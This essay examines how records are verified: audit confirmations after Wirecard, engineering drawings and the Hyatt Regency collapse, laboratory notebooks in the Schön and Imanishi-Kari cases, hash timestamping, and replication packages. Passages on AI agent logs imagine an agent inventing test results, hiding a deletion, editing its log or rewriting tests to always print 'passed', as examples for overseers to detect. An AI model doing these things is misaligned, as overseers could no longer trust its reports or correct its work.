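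The courts have not yet settled who was responsible for the fraud. A Munich court declared Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 accounts void because they overstated the company's assets, but according to BTW Media, the court did not need to decide whether particular bank confirmations were forged. Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, says he was a victim of the fraud. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reports that the judges in his criminal trial called that theory untenable in September, and Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) gives January 14 as the expected date of the verdict.

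### What the confirmation rules now require

The current American standard on confirmation, PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), applies to fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. The explanatory release, PCAOB (2023), shows that the board had been considering a revision since 2009, largely because email and online services were replacing letters. Wirecard, whose shares were not registered with the SEC, was only a small part of the reason, and the release mentions it in a footnote on recent frauds.

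The standard does address what went wrong there. It adds cash to the items that auditors should confirm. For cash held at a bank, the auditor should either get the bank's confirmation or look directly at the bank's information, for example on its secure website. The auditor must choose which balances to check, and must exchange the request and reply directly with the bank. If the bank replies to the company instead, the auditor should ask it to resend the reply to the auditor.

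Auditors should also consider whether the person replying has a reason to lie. A missing signature, or a reply from an address other than the one on the request, may mean that someone has intercepted the exchange. According to the standard, a blank form, on which the bank fills in the balance, may give better evidence than one that asks the bank to confirm a figure, though fewer recipients may reply. Because the lack of a reply is weak evidence, an auditor cannot rely solely on letters that request a reply only if the recipient disagrees.

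Many banks now answer confirmation requests only through an online intermediary, so the auditor has to make sure that the company can't override the intermediary's controls. These checks depend on auditors following the rules. PCAOB inspectors have continued to find audits in which the company's staff sent or received the confirmations, and one American firm, BF Borgers, invented workpapers.

Some auditors have suggested a cheaper method, in which an algorithm checks whether a company's entries for sales, receivables and cash move together as they should. *Collecting Better Evidence* objects that this uses company data to validate company data. McKesson's false entries would probably have passed, because the conspirators made the sales, debts and payments fit one another. A forger can easily add more documents to such a trail, but they give the auditor almost no new evidence. A trail is only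 as reliable as the first link that the audited party does not control. At McKesson, that link was the foreign customers, whom the auditors did not contact.

### Logs of an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in steps by having other software run commands, edit files or send messages. The software that passes on these requests and returns the results can log every action. The model usually also writes its own account, such as a report at the end of the task. Accurate or not, this account is like an expert's statement about their own work. The log is stronger evidence, as long as the agent cannot change it.

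An overseer can vouch and trace between an agent's report and its log. Suppose an agent has repaired a payroll program and reports that all 214 tests passed. To vouch this claim, the overseer looks in the log for the command that ran the tests and for its output. If neither is there, the agent probably invented the result. To trace, the overseer picks out actions in the log, such as deleting a file or switching off a test, and checks whether the report mentions them. Tracing can reveal a deletion that the report left out, which vouching alone would miss.

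If the agent can run commands on the machine that stores the log, it may be able to edit the log too, which makes the log no more reliable than an internal document. The Clark–Wilson model avoids this problem by requiring a log that can't be altered. As *Banking and Bookkeeping* explains, each entry must also hold enough information to reconstruct the transaction. For an agent, that means storing each command and its result in full, preferably on a computer the agent can't reach. Tamper-evident timestamps can reveal later changes to an entry, but not whether it was false when it was written.

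A log also misses whatever its designers chose not to record. *Banking and Bookkeeping* describes a bank that did not audit changes of address. A cashier found that he could change a customer's address, issue an extra bank card, and change the address back. An agent's log has a similar gap if it records file edits but not messages sent over the internet. And if the agent rewrites the test program to always print "passed", an accurate log will show that the program printed "passed". To detect this, the overseer has to notice the edit or run the original tests on a clean copy of the code.

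Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Many software agents will fall outside the high-risk category. Article 12 also doesn't require an outsider to hold the logs, so an investigator may have to rely on records that the company under investigation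 has kept.

Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann and colleagues proposed activity logs, agent identifiers and real-time monitoring in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). They also considered what the providers of the hardware and software that agents use could contribute. These providers could supply records kept separately from the agent's log. If an agent makes a payment, for example, the bank has its own record of the amount and the recipient. An overseer who doubts the agent's log can compare it with the bank's record, but should get that record directly from the bank.

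## Engineering drawings: a standard notation with stated tolerances

Unlike the records auditors check, an engineering drawing is made before the thing it describes. A designer draws a part, a manufacturer who may never have met the designer makes it, and an inspector checks it against the drawing and accepts or rejects it. This works only if all three read the drawing the same way.

Suppose a designer wants a fitter to bolt together two identical steel plates, each with four holes. The drawing shows the plate from the front and from the side, and projection rules determine where each view goes. The view from the right goes to the right of the front view in the system usually used in America, and to the left in the system common in Europe. A machinist who confused the two could put a feature on the wrong side of the part, so the drawing includes a symbol identifying the system.

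The dimensions on a drawing give the intended sizes and distances, and the tolerances give the permitted error, since no machine cuts metal exactly. If two holes should be 2.000 inches apart with a tolerance of ±0.010, the inspector accepts any distance from 1.990 to 2.010 inches. Everyone measures from an agreed point, line or surface, called a datum.

A title block in the corner gives the part number, the material and the drawing standard, with the signatures of the people who drew, checked and approved the drawing. If the designer moves a hole, the drawing gets a new revision number, and a table lists what changed, when, and who approved it. The inspector needs to know which revision the factory used, because a plate made correctly to revision 2 may not meet revision 3.

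### How drawings acquired one reading

Drawings with plain ± tolerances left a lot open. Sandia Corporation designed nuclear weapons for the US government and sent its drawings to factories that were often thousands of miles away. It listed 16 questions that an apparently complete drawing of the four-hole plate did not answer, including whether the inspector should measure the holes from the edge of the plate or from one another, and how square the corner must be (Sandia Corporation, 1959). If the corner is slightly out of square, two careful inspectors who start from different points on the edge will get different distances, and one may reject a plate that the other accepts.

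The British had met this problem during the Second World War, when they needed many subcontractors to make parts that fitted together. According to CircuitousRoot, a hobbyists' history of technical drawing, an engineer named Stanley Parker had begun working on a more exact method in 1938. In 1942 the Admiralty set up a committee to apply his ideas to the drawings of a naval weapon, so that new contractors could help produce it. Britain's national drawing standard, BS 308, dated from 1927 but did not include Parker's methods until 1953. The first edition of the American standard Y14.5 followed in 1957. Parker wrote his requirements in words, which later standards largely replaced with symbols.

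In 2000 Britain withdrew BS 308 in favour of BS 8888, which mainly directs readers to the rules of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ZEISS, which makes measuring equipment, lists among these ISO 1101 for tolerances of form and location, ISO 5459 for datums and ISO 8015 for general principles. American firms mostly use Y14.5, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) now publishes. The two systems still differ in places. Under ASME's default rule, the size limits on a pin also restrict how bent it may be, while ISO treats size and straightness separately unless the drawing links them. The same drawing can therefore be read in two ways unless its title block names the standard.

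### Why a round zone is better than a square one

In Sandia's example, the bolts are 0.250 inches thick. If each hole may be off by up to 0.010 inches both horizontally and vertically, its centre must lie in a square with sides of 0.020 inches. A designer who accepts a hole at a corner of that square therefore accepts an error of √(0.010² + 0.010²) ≈ 0.014 inches from the intended position.

A hole that is 0.012 inches too far right and 0.005 inches too high has its centre √(0.012² + 0.005²) = 0.013 inches from the intended position. That is closer than the corner, but the inspector still has to reject the hole because 0.012 is more than the 0.010 allowed.

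Geometric tolerancing replaces the square tolerance zone with the circle drawn through its corners. If the square extends a distance *a* to each side of the centre, its area is (2*a*)² = 4*a*². The circle has a radius of √2 · *a*, so its area is 2π*a*². This is π/2 times the square's area, so the machinist has about 57% more area in which to place the hole. The reduction in rejected plates is usually much smaller, since most holes land near the middle.

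The parts still fit with the extra area. In the worst case, a hole in one plate is 0.014 inches too far left and the matching hole in the other is 0.014 inches too far right, so the centres are 0.028 inches apart. If both holes are 0.278 inches wide, the opening they share is 0.278 − 0.028 = 0.250 inches across, and the bolt just passes through. Sandia adopted the method in 1955 and found that suppliers were often dismayed because they thought the tolerances had become tighter.

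### A test that needs no design skill

An inspector could measure each hole and calculate its distance from the intended position, but a gauge is quicker. For this plate, it is a block with four pins, each 0.250 inches thick, standing exactly where the centres of the holes should be. If the plate drops over the pins, the holes are in the right places. (This version of the gauge assumes that the drawing gives the datum hole the same tolerance as the other three.)

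The gauge also allows a larger hole to be further out of place, without anyone having to calculate how much further. A hole 0.278 inches wide leaves 0.014 inches of room around the gauge's pin, so the hole's centre can be off by that much. A hole 0.288 inches wide, the largest the drawing allows, leaves 0.019 inches. Designers can permit this extra error because a bolt will still pass through the larger hole. They call the rule "maximum material condition", after the state in which the part contains the most metal, which for a hole means its smallest size.

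The inspector checks the size of the holes with two plugs. The "go" plug, 0.278 inches thick, must enter each hole, and the "no-go" plug, 0.288 inches thick, must not. The inspector doesn't have to find the exact centre of a hole, which is difficult. eFunda, an engineering reference site, points out that a plain ± tolerance leaves unclear what the "center" of an actual hole means.

A simple pin gauge suits a square zone badly because it can safely accept only the largest circle that fits inside the square, about 78% of the permitted area. Sandia's inspectors would have had to remeasure every plate that failed the gauge by a slower method, in case the hole was in one of the corners.

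With the right gauge, someone who has never designed anything can accept or reject a thousand plates a day, because the designer's knowledge is built into the size and position of the gauge's pins. The pins wear down, so someone still has to check the gauge from time to time.

But the gauge tests only whether the plate matches the drawing. If the designer chose bolts too weak for the load, the factory could make every plate exactly as drawn and every joint could still break. Finding that error takes a calculation or a strength test.

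### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On July 17, 1981, two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell onto a crowd at a dance, killing 114 people. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) traced the failure to a joint whose design had changed during construction.

The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original drawings, six long steel rods ran from the roof through the beams of the fourth-floor walkway down to the second-floor walkway. Each beam rested on a nut and washer on the rod, so the rods carried the weight of each walkway directly. The steel fabricator, Havens Steel Company, proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones, one running from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and the other from that beam to the lower walkway.

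When two people hang from one rope, each person's grip carries only that person's weight. If the lower one lets go of the rope and holds on to the upper one's legs, the rope carries the same weight as before, but the upper person's grip has to carry twice as much. At the hotel, the load on the joints between the fourth-floor beams and the upper rods doubled in the same way.

The table gives the Bureau's figures for one such joint, in kips (thousands of pounds of force).

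| | One long rod (original) | Two rods (as built) |
|---|---|---|
| Load the joint had to be designed for | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Breaking strength expected under the building code | 33.9 | 68 |
| Estimated actual strength | 20.5 | 18.6 |
| Highest load on any joint that evening | 11.5 (if built this way) | 21.4 |

The original joint had only about 60% of the strength the code implied, but it would have held that evening. The new joint could barely support the empty walkways. Their own weight put 18,900 pounds on the most heavily loaded joint, and the Bureau estimated that no more than 63 people were standing on the walkways when they fell.

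The National Bureau of Standards found that the finished walkways generally matched the fabricator's shop drawings, the detailed drawings a workshop uses to cut and assemble steel. It also found that neither the materials nor the workmanship played a significant role in the collapse. An inspector who compared the joint with its shop drawing would have had no reason to reject it.

### How the change got through

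According to a state appeal court's opinion, *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Smith, 1988), Jack Gillum, president of the engineering firm G.C.E., had put his professional seal on the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, who worked under him, was in charge of the project.

Engineers often leave the design of a steel joint to the fabricator, and signal this by the way they draw it. This joint was the most important detail in the walkways, and Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to design it. But his drawing looked like a finished design, and it omitted load figures that had been on his early sketches. Havens therefore assumed that the engineers had already designed the joint.

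A technician at G.C.E. compared the shop drawings with the structural drawings, noticed that one rod had become two, and asked Duncan about it. Duncan answered that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". The notation let someone junior spot the change, but deciding whether the change was safe required calculations, and the hearing commission found that Duncan had not done the necessary ones. He said he had done one of them, but the firm's files contained no record of it.

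An architect testified that Duncan had also assured him the new arrangement was sound. The engineers disputed this and said the conversation had been about appearance. According to the engineering firm WJE, someone approved the change by telephone.

The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all put review stamps on the shop drawings before they went out. G.C.E.'s procedures required a detailed check of joints like this one, but Duncan did not do one. After the collapse, the mayor's office tried and failed to get the original design calculations and any change orders to the Bureau's investigators. A numbered revision would have recorded who changed the rods and why, though it could not have shown that the new joint was strong enough.

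G.C.E. had one more chance to find the error when part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction and the owner paid the firm to check the design of the whole atrium. The firm reported that it had "checked the suspended bridges and found them to be satisfactory", but it had checked only the roof steel.

### What a signature proves

The Missouri licensing board revoked the licences of Duncan, Gillum and the firm. Gillum argued that he could not answer for shop drawings prepared after he sealed his own, because another company's employees had made them and he had no authority over those employees. That is a reasonable objection to most kinds of blame, but Missouri law made an engineer who sealed any plan responsible for the whole engineering project unless he disclaimed particular documents in writing. Gillum had not done so. The court upheld the revocations, though it struck out one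 finding against him because it was not in the board's complaint.

Gillum's professional society, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), was more lenient than the licensing authorities, which had found him grossly negligent in his own right for sealing the drawings without making sure that anyone had reviewed them. ASCE (2007) reports that the society's conduct committee recommended expelling him. The board instead suspended him for three years, holding that he was "vicariously responsible" but not grossly negligent.

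The seal and stamps showed whom to hold responsible, and the threat of losing a licence presumably makes many engineers more careful. But the seal and stamps were poor evidence that anyone had checked the joint, because each of the three reviewers who stamped the drawing may have assumed that another had done the hard part. A hotel owner who knew no engineering could have asked to see the calculation for the joint, much as WorldCom's auditors asked for the papers behind its entries. If nobody could produce it, the owner would have had little reason to rely on the stamps. Owners can also hire an independent engineer to repeat the calculations, although a Florida footbridge collapsed in 2018 after an outside firm had reviewed its design.

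### Fixing the test before the work

When a designer sets a tolerance before the factory cuts any metal, neither the factory nor the inspector can adjust the standard to suit the finished part. The Hyatt engineers' report that the walkways were "satisfactory" gave the owner nothing specific to test. If they had written that each fourth-floor joint could carry 68 kips, the strength expected under the code, another engineer could have disproved it with a calculation or a test on a sample joint. The building code had set the requirement in advance, but nobody had to state the joint's strength alongside it.

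The same precaution is useful with any expert, including an AI system. If an AI agent writes a payroll program and then writes its tests, the tests may only confirm what the program already does. An overseer can instead set the tests first, with exact inputs and the exact pay that should result, and keep them where the agent cannot edit them. Mathematicians can go further with machine-checked proofs, where a computer checks every step against a theorem stated in a formal language.

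Choosing the criteria still takes expertise. The square tolerance zone was clear and set in advance, but it rejected plates that would have fitted. A payroll test that covers only full-time staff will pass a program that underpays everyone else, so someone who understands payroll has to decide what the tests cover.

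## Laboratory notebooks: records made at the time

Researchers can't describe a discovery in advance, so they record what they do and see as they work. The rules of the traditional laboratory notebook make these entries hard to change later, when the researcher knows which result would have been most useful.

A chemist who records a yield of 62% in pencil could later rub out the 6 and make it 82%. Notebook rules therefore require ink and forbid erasures. *Lab Notebooks and Record Keeping Procedures*, guidance from the University of Puerto Rico at Mayagüez, requires researchers to draw a line through a mistake, write the correct figure in the margin, and add their initials and the date. Anyone can then see the old figure and when it changed.

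The chemist might instead tear out the page, but in a bound notebook with numbered pages, this leaves a gap. The US National Institutes of Health's *Guide for Keeping Laboratory Records*, written for its staff, rules out loose-leaf and spiral notebooks because their pages come out so easily that the Patent Office gives them "no credence". The chemist might also add an invented experiment in the blank space under her March entry. According to UM Ventures' *Lab Notebooks*, researchers can guard against this by signing and dating each entry directly below its last line and leaving little white space.

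A researcher could copy her notebook into a new one and change a yield. Having a witness sign each page soon after she writes it makes this harder, because the witness would have to sign the new pages too. The National Cancer Institute's *Guide for Keeping Laboratory Records* calls for someone who knows the field but isn't one of the inventors to state on each page that they have "read and understood" it. The signature is evidence that the page existed on that date and made sense to a competent reader, but not that the recorded yield is correct, unless the witness also watched the experiment.

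### Patents and the witness's signature

These rules mattered in American law because the United States gave patents to the first person to invent something, while most other countries gave them to the first to apply. Suppose Ames builds a working pump in January and applies for a patent in December. Brandt independently builds the same pump in April and applies in June. Most other countries would have given Brandt the patent. In the United States, Ames could start an interference, a Patent Office proceeding to decide who had invented the pump first. The University at Buffalo advised its researchers that a carefully kept notebook could help them in such a dispute.

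Ames had a reason to claim an early date, so her testimony alone wasn't enough. The law firm Wiggin and Dana explains that someone independent had to corroborate it, usually a witness who had read, understood and signed her records soon after she made them. Co-inventors could not vouch for each other, as FindLaw's *Ignore U.S. Research Record Keeping Principles at the Peril of Your U.S. Patent Portfolio* points out. The witness requirement was a form of separation of duties, though often a weak one, since the witness might work for the company that would own the patent.

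For applications first filed on or after March 16, 2013, the America Invents Act gives priority to the first inventor to file. Brandt would now normally win, however good Ames's notebook was. Ames could still use her notebook to show that Brandt had taken the idea from her, because the Act replaced interferences with proceedings to settle such claims. The National Cancer Institute still recommends having a witness sign the notebook, but far fewer patents now depend on that signature.

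### Industrial Bio-Test and Good Laboratory Practice

Government regulators became more interested in laboratory records in the 1970s. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, tested drugs, pesticides and food additives on animals, and its clients used the reports to show regulators that their products were safe. Rosner and Markowitz, in *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It*, describe it as the largest private laboratory in the country. It ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35% to 40% of all those done in American private laboratories.

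The Food and Drug Administration sent an expert to IBT's laboratory because of mistakes and inconsistencies in the data. RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk* reports that he found animals living in unhealthy conditions, incomplete data and entirely invented records. According to the laboratory supplier OnePointe Solutions, he kept finding an abbreviation in the raw data that turned out to mean "too badly decomposed". Regulators later audited 867 of IBT's studies and judged 618 invalid. Courts convicted several people involved, and the company closed.

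RQA adds that a wider FDA survey found similar problems at other laboratories. The FDA responded with *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (21 CFR Part 58), which took effect in June 1979. It applies to laboratory and animal studies that companies use as evidence that FDA-regulated products are safe.

Suppose rat 47 dies on day 200 of a study. The laboratory must already have a written protocol for what staff will do with the body. The technician promptly records the death in ink, with initials and the date, and anyone who later corrects the entry must leave the original readable and give a reason. One named person, the study director, is responsible for the whole study. A quality assurance unit, independent of the people running the study, inspects the work and compares the final report with the raw data. The laboratory archives the raw data, and the FDA can disqualify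 laboratories that break the rules.

An inspector can therefore trace rat 47 from the final report back to the technician's sheet, or from the sheet to the report. *Going GLP* describes the rules as a system of management controls, so they have limits. A study can comply with every rule and still fail to detect that a chemical is poisonous, because the researchers chose a strain of rat that isn't sensitive to it or used too few rats to detect a small risk.

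### From ink to electronic records

In the 1990s, FDA staff began to summarise good records with the acronym ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. When a technician weighs a rat, the technician must initial the weight to show who recorded it, and write it clearly enough for someone else to read years later. The technician must write it down at the balance, not from memory later. The laboratory must keep that first record or a true copy of it, even if somebody types up a neater version. The recorded weight must also be correct.

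An inspector can judge much about a laboratory record by reading it, but not whether it is accurate. To check accuracy, the inspector might test the balance with a standard weight or see whether a rat's recorded weight is plausible given the previous week's. A record can also appear to have been made at the time when it wasn't, because a technician can write an entry on Friday and date it Monday.

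Computers can date entries automatically. The FDA's 1997 rules on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, require systems to keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail of who created, changed or deleted an entry. A change must not hide the earlier value, just as a crossed-out number in a paper notebook must stay readable. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as approval or authorship. These protections fail if technicians share a password, or if someone who wants to change a result can reset the system clock.

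Part 58 does not cover most basic science, and academic researchers have usually worked under looser rules. NIH's *Guidelines on the Conduct of Research* (2026), which apply to the agency's own scientists, now include guidance on electronic research records.

### Jan Hendrik Schön: no raw data to examine

Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported several breakthroughs around 2000, including a transistor made from a single molecule. Other physicists noticed that his data were too perfect and that different experiments had identical noise, the random variation in a measurement (Physics World). In 2002 Bell Labs appointed five scientists to investigate.

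Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002), in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, found that Schön had not systematically kept proper laboratory records. He had deleted almost all his raw data files, reportedly because his old computer lacked memory. He no longer had any working devices to test, and no colleague had witnessed his most important results. The committee concluded that nobody could directly confirm or refute his claims.

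The investigating committee could still compare the figures in Schön's papers, because electronic drafts contained the processed data he had used to plot them. He had used the same curves for different materials and had sometimes replaced measurements with mathematical functions. One figure on superconductivity in a plastic showed identical curves several times. Schön admitted that many of the data were wrong, but said he had only wanted to make a more convincing case for behavior he had really observed.

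Beasley and colleagues found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations they examined. Six of the others were troubling, but the evidence was not compelling. Because Schön's records were missing, no one could directly test whether there had been real measurements behind the false figures. Their absence did not prove misconduct, since a careless but honest physicist might also have lost them.

The investigators cleared Schön's coauthors of misconduct but had more trouble deciding how far each should have checked his work. Coauthors have to trust colleagues in other specialities to some extent. But if one had watched a measurement and signed the raw data, as a patent witness might, Schön would have had to deceive someone who was present.

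### Thereza Imanishi-Kari: an untidy notebook

The immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari, then at MIT, had plenty of records, and investigators argued about them for years. In 1986 she, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and four others reported in the journal *Cell* that inserting a gene into mice changed the antibodies the animals' own genes produced. Margot O'Toole, a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory, found 17 notebook pages that seemed inconsistent with the paper. Scientists at Tufts, MIT and NIH investigated and found no fraud, though the NIH panel found errors that needed correcting.

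A congressional subcommittee had the notebooks checked by Secret Service examiners, who usually worked on documents such as currency and birth certificates. In 1994 the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which investigates misconduct in federally funded health research, concluded that Imanishi-Kari had fabricated data. The government proposed barring her from federal grants for ten years.

Imanishi-Kari appealed. A three-member panel of the HHS Departmental Appeals Board held a six-week hearing, with more than 70 original notebooks in evidence, and explained its decision in *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996). The Secret Service had assumed that her main notebook was a chronological record written during the experiments. It found pages dated 1984 whose paper, ink and pen impressions seemed to link them to pages from 1986. Some pages dated 1985 also carried greenish printouts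 from a radiation counter, but the green printouts in other researchers' notebooks were all dated January 1984 or earlier.

But Imanishi-Kari had never kept that sort of notebook. She left printouts in folders or loose around her office and sorted them months later, often estimating the dates. She put the pages into a binder only in 1988, on a lawyer's advice, after Congress demanded her records. A page she wrote in 1986 could therefore hold real results from 1984. The green printouts proved little either, because the Secret Service had only some of the notebooks from the period, and many researchers threw their printouts away.

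The examiners had also tried to find out what a normal MIT notebook looked like. Some researchers used bound books with numbered pages, while others kept loose papers in folders, with dates years apart and in no clear order. The panel concluded there was no norm. It pointed out that one ink examiner relied partly on his own "cryptic" notes, and that other analysts could not have reconstructed his conclusions from some of the Secret Service's worksheets.

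The contents of the disputed pages also counted against fabrication. Most of the data ORI called false did not appear in the paper, and many of the results were strange or contradictory. One of ORI's experts testified that people who fake experiments usually produce data that are too accurate.

In June 1996, in *Imanishi-Kari's Appeal*, the panel rejected all the charges, of which Ehrlich counts 19. In a letter criticising the panel, Ehrlich points out that two of its three members were lawyers from the health department. But the third was a virologist and immunologist, and the panel had to settle a legal question, whether ORI had shown that fraud was more likely than not. The panel did not rule out fraud completely, and it criticised Imanishi-Kari's record-keeping.

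How much an untidy notebook should count against someone depends on how many honest researchers keep one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 researchers under suspicion have fabricated data. If 70% of the fabricators and 60% of the honest researchers have untidy notebooks, that makes 35 fabricators and 570 honest people. An untidy notebook then raises the probability of fabrication from 5% to 35/605, or about 6%. Identical noise in curves from different experiments, as in Schön's papers, is much stronger evidence. If half the fabricators but only one in 1,000 honest researchers publish such curves, that makes 25 fabricators and about one honest person, so finding them raises the probability from 5% to about 96%.

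The notebook rules would have protected both Imanishi-Kari and her critics. Dated pages signed by a witness could have settled most of the Secret Service's questions within days. She had offered to let doubters repeat the experiments in her laboratory, but the panel knew of nobody who had accepted.

### Linking entries with hashes

The case gave Scott Stornetta, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, the idea for a new kind of record. Discover (1992) reports that he read about it in 1989 and realised that tampering would have been almost impossible to detect if Imanishi-Kari had kept her notes on a computer. The article, written four years before the panel cleared her, treats tampering with the paper notebooks as a fact. He and the cryptographer Stuart Haber set out to protect digital files from tampering, as sewn and numbered pages protect a paper notebook. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital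 Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) used a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short digital fingerprint called a hash. A hash is easy to calculate, but finding two different files with the same hash should take an infeasible amount of computing.

A simplified example with three-digit hashes shows how linking works. A researcher records three weights in a notebook. She calculates each entry's hash by adding the previous hash to the weight, squaring the sum and keeping the last three digits.

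| Entry | Weight (mg) | Calculation | Hash | Hash if the first weight becomes 421 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 412² = 169,744 | 744 | 241 |
| 2 | 398 | (398 + 744)² = 1,304,164 | 164 | 321 |
| 3 | 405 | (405 + 164)² = 323,761 | 761 | 076 |

She sends the last hash, 761, to an outsider. If she later changes the first weight to 421, the last hash becomes 076, and the outsider can tell that the notebook has changed even without having seen the original. This toy function is easy to cheat. 412² and 588² both end in 744, so she could replace 412 with 588 and nobody would notice. A real hash function has to make such pairs infeasible to find.

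The outsider is essential, because a researcher who keeps the only copy of the chain can change an entry and recalculate everything after it. In Haber and Stornetta's scheme, many clients send hashes of their documents to a time-stamping service, and the documents themselves stay private. The service's *n*th certificate is

*Cₙ* = (*n*, *tₙ*, *IDₙ*, *yₙ*; *Lₙ*), where *Lₙ* = (*tₙ₋₁*, *IDₙ₋₁*, *yₙ₋₁*, *H*(*Lₙ₋₁*)).

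Here *t* is the time, *ID* identifies the client and *y* is the hash of the client's document. *L* links the certificate to the previous one, and *H* is the service's own hash function. The service signs each certificate and tells each client who came next. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for their certificate, which should contain the hash of the document in question.

Even a dishonest timestamping service cannot easily backdate a document, because other clients already hold the certificates that followed the false date. It cannot postdate one either, because it would need hashes that nobody has sent yet. The remaining attack is to fabricate a chain of certificates longer than the most suspicious challenger would check. To make that harder, the inventors published a combined hash every week in *The New York Times*, which libraries around the world keep. In Bailey's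 (2024) interview, *The Blockchain Was Invented For NFTs, Not Currency*, Haber called the system "tamper-evident" rather than tamper-proof.

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, reduced the work of checking a time-stamp by combining hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on until one hash was left. With a million documents, each client needs only about 20 other hashes to show that their document contributed to the published hash. For a laboratory notebook, though, they thought a simple chain of hashes was more straightforward because it also establishes the order of the entries.

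A timestamp of this kind proves that a document existed by a certain time and has not changed since. It doesn't prove that the document is true or that it was written at the time of the work it describes, since a researcher could stamp an entry today about an experiment supposedly done last month. A researcher could also stamp two contradictory results and later produce only the convenient one. Haber and Stornetta also suggested that companies stamp their documents routinely, because by the time anyone learned which ones were incriminating, it would be too late to alter them. An overseer could timestamp an AI agent's log or its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before or while it answers, which is in some ways its notebook.

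If Imanishi-Kari's counter had timestamped a hash of its results every night, there would hardly have been a dispute over when its green paper tapes were printed. Timestamps would not have stopped Schön from inventing data, because he could have made up a curve and timestamped it the same day. They would not have recovered his deleted files, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash.

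## Replication packages: work that others can run again

Jan Hendrik Schön was able to publish invented curves partly because readers never saw the measurements behind them. The leading economics journals now make such fabrication harder by requiring a replication package, which contains the data and code behind a paper's results. A paper is computationally reproducible if running its authors' code on their data gives the published numbers.

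Suppose an economist surveys 3,000 workers and reports that a training scheme raised wages by 4.2%. Her package starts with the raw survey answers. One program cleans them, for instance by converting weekly pay to hourly pay, and a second program estimates the effect of the training and prints the paper's tables. A README file lists the software versions she used, how long the programs take to run, and which program produces each table.

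The American Economic Association (AEA) asks for all these items in the February 2026 version of its *Data and Code Availability Policy*, which covers its journals, including the *American Economic Review*. Authors must supply the cleaning program even if they can't share the raw data. They must also explain where the data came from and how an independent researcher could get them, with the likely cost and delay. A sceptic can then get the data from the source instead of relying on the author's copy.

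### What the data editor checks

Before the AEA accepts a paper, a team under its data editor, the economist Lars Vilhuber, tests the package. The team looks for missing parts, runs the programs on its own computers and compares the results with the paper. A program that reads the survey from a folder on the author's laptop will fail on anyone else's computer, so the data editor advises authors to write for people who have none of their files or software. The team sends the authors a report on what to fix, and most papers need no more than two rounds. The approved package becomes the official version, and authors can revise it only under a separate policy.

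Undergraduates do almost all the checks, after about 20 hours of training. The AEA Data Editor has counted 201 of them so far, who worked on about 2,791 manuscripts and 4,470 reports. Few of these students could have written the papers, but they can check whether a program produces the published number, much as a factory inspector can check a plate against a gauge without knowing how to design one. The AEA pays for their work, and the editor expects cuts to the budget.

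Economists took more than thirty years to get this far. In 1986 Dewald, Thursby and Anderson reported on a two-year project in which they collected programs and data from authors in the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* and tried to reproduce the published results. They concluded that inadvertent errors were common. The *American Economic Review* at first relied on authors to share data with anyone who asked. Its 2004 policy required them to deposit their data and code with the journal, but nobody routinely ran the code before publication. The AEA appointed Vilhuber in 2018, and his lab began testing packages in September 2019.

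### How often the numbers come back

Published success rates for reproducing papers' results run from about a quarter to well over 90%, largely because researchers start from different sets of papers. The lowest rate comes from a 2018 study in which researchers chose 204 papers in *Science* at random and asked their authors for data and code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers could reproduce the results of only 26% of the papers.

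Herbert and colleagues studied articles in the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, which required authors to deposit their files, so they didn't have to ask for them. They left out papers with confidential data and reproduced 68 of the 162 eligible articles, or 42%. Those articles were published before the data editor's checks began, so a package could be archived without anyone having checked that it worked.

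*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. Teams of researchers studied 110 papers from 2022 and 2023 and reproduced more than 85% of the published claims. All the papers came from journals that require authors to share data and code, and most of these journals have a data editor. The teams usually chose papers from a shortlist, and the sample favours studies with public data. Brodeur and colleagues therefore treat their figure as a possible upper bound.

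Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, drew a random sample of 384 papers from three leading political science journals, covering 2010 to 2025. In their system, an AI model directs ordinary programs that download each package, run the code and compare the output with the paper's regression tables. Of the 384 papers, 109 had no package and 24 relied on restricted data. The system fully reproduced 237 of the remaining 251, which is 94% of the papers with usable packages but only 62% of the whole sample.

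| Study | Papers it counts | Fully reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 request to *Science* authors | 204 random papers, whether or not the authors sent files | 26% |
| Herbert and colleagues | 162 papers with accessible data, from a journal requiring deposit | 42% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 110 recent papers, mostly from journals with data editors | over 85% (of claims) |
| Xu and Yang | 384 random papers from three journals | 62% |
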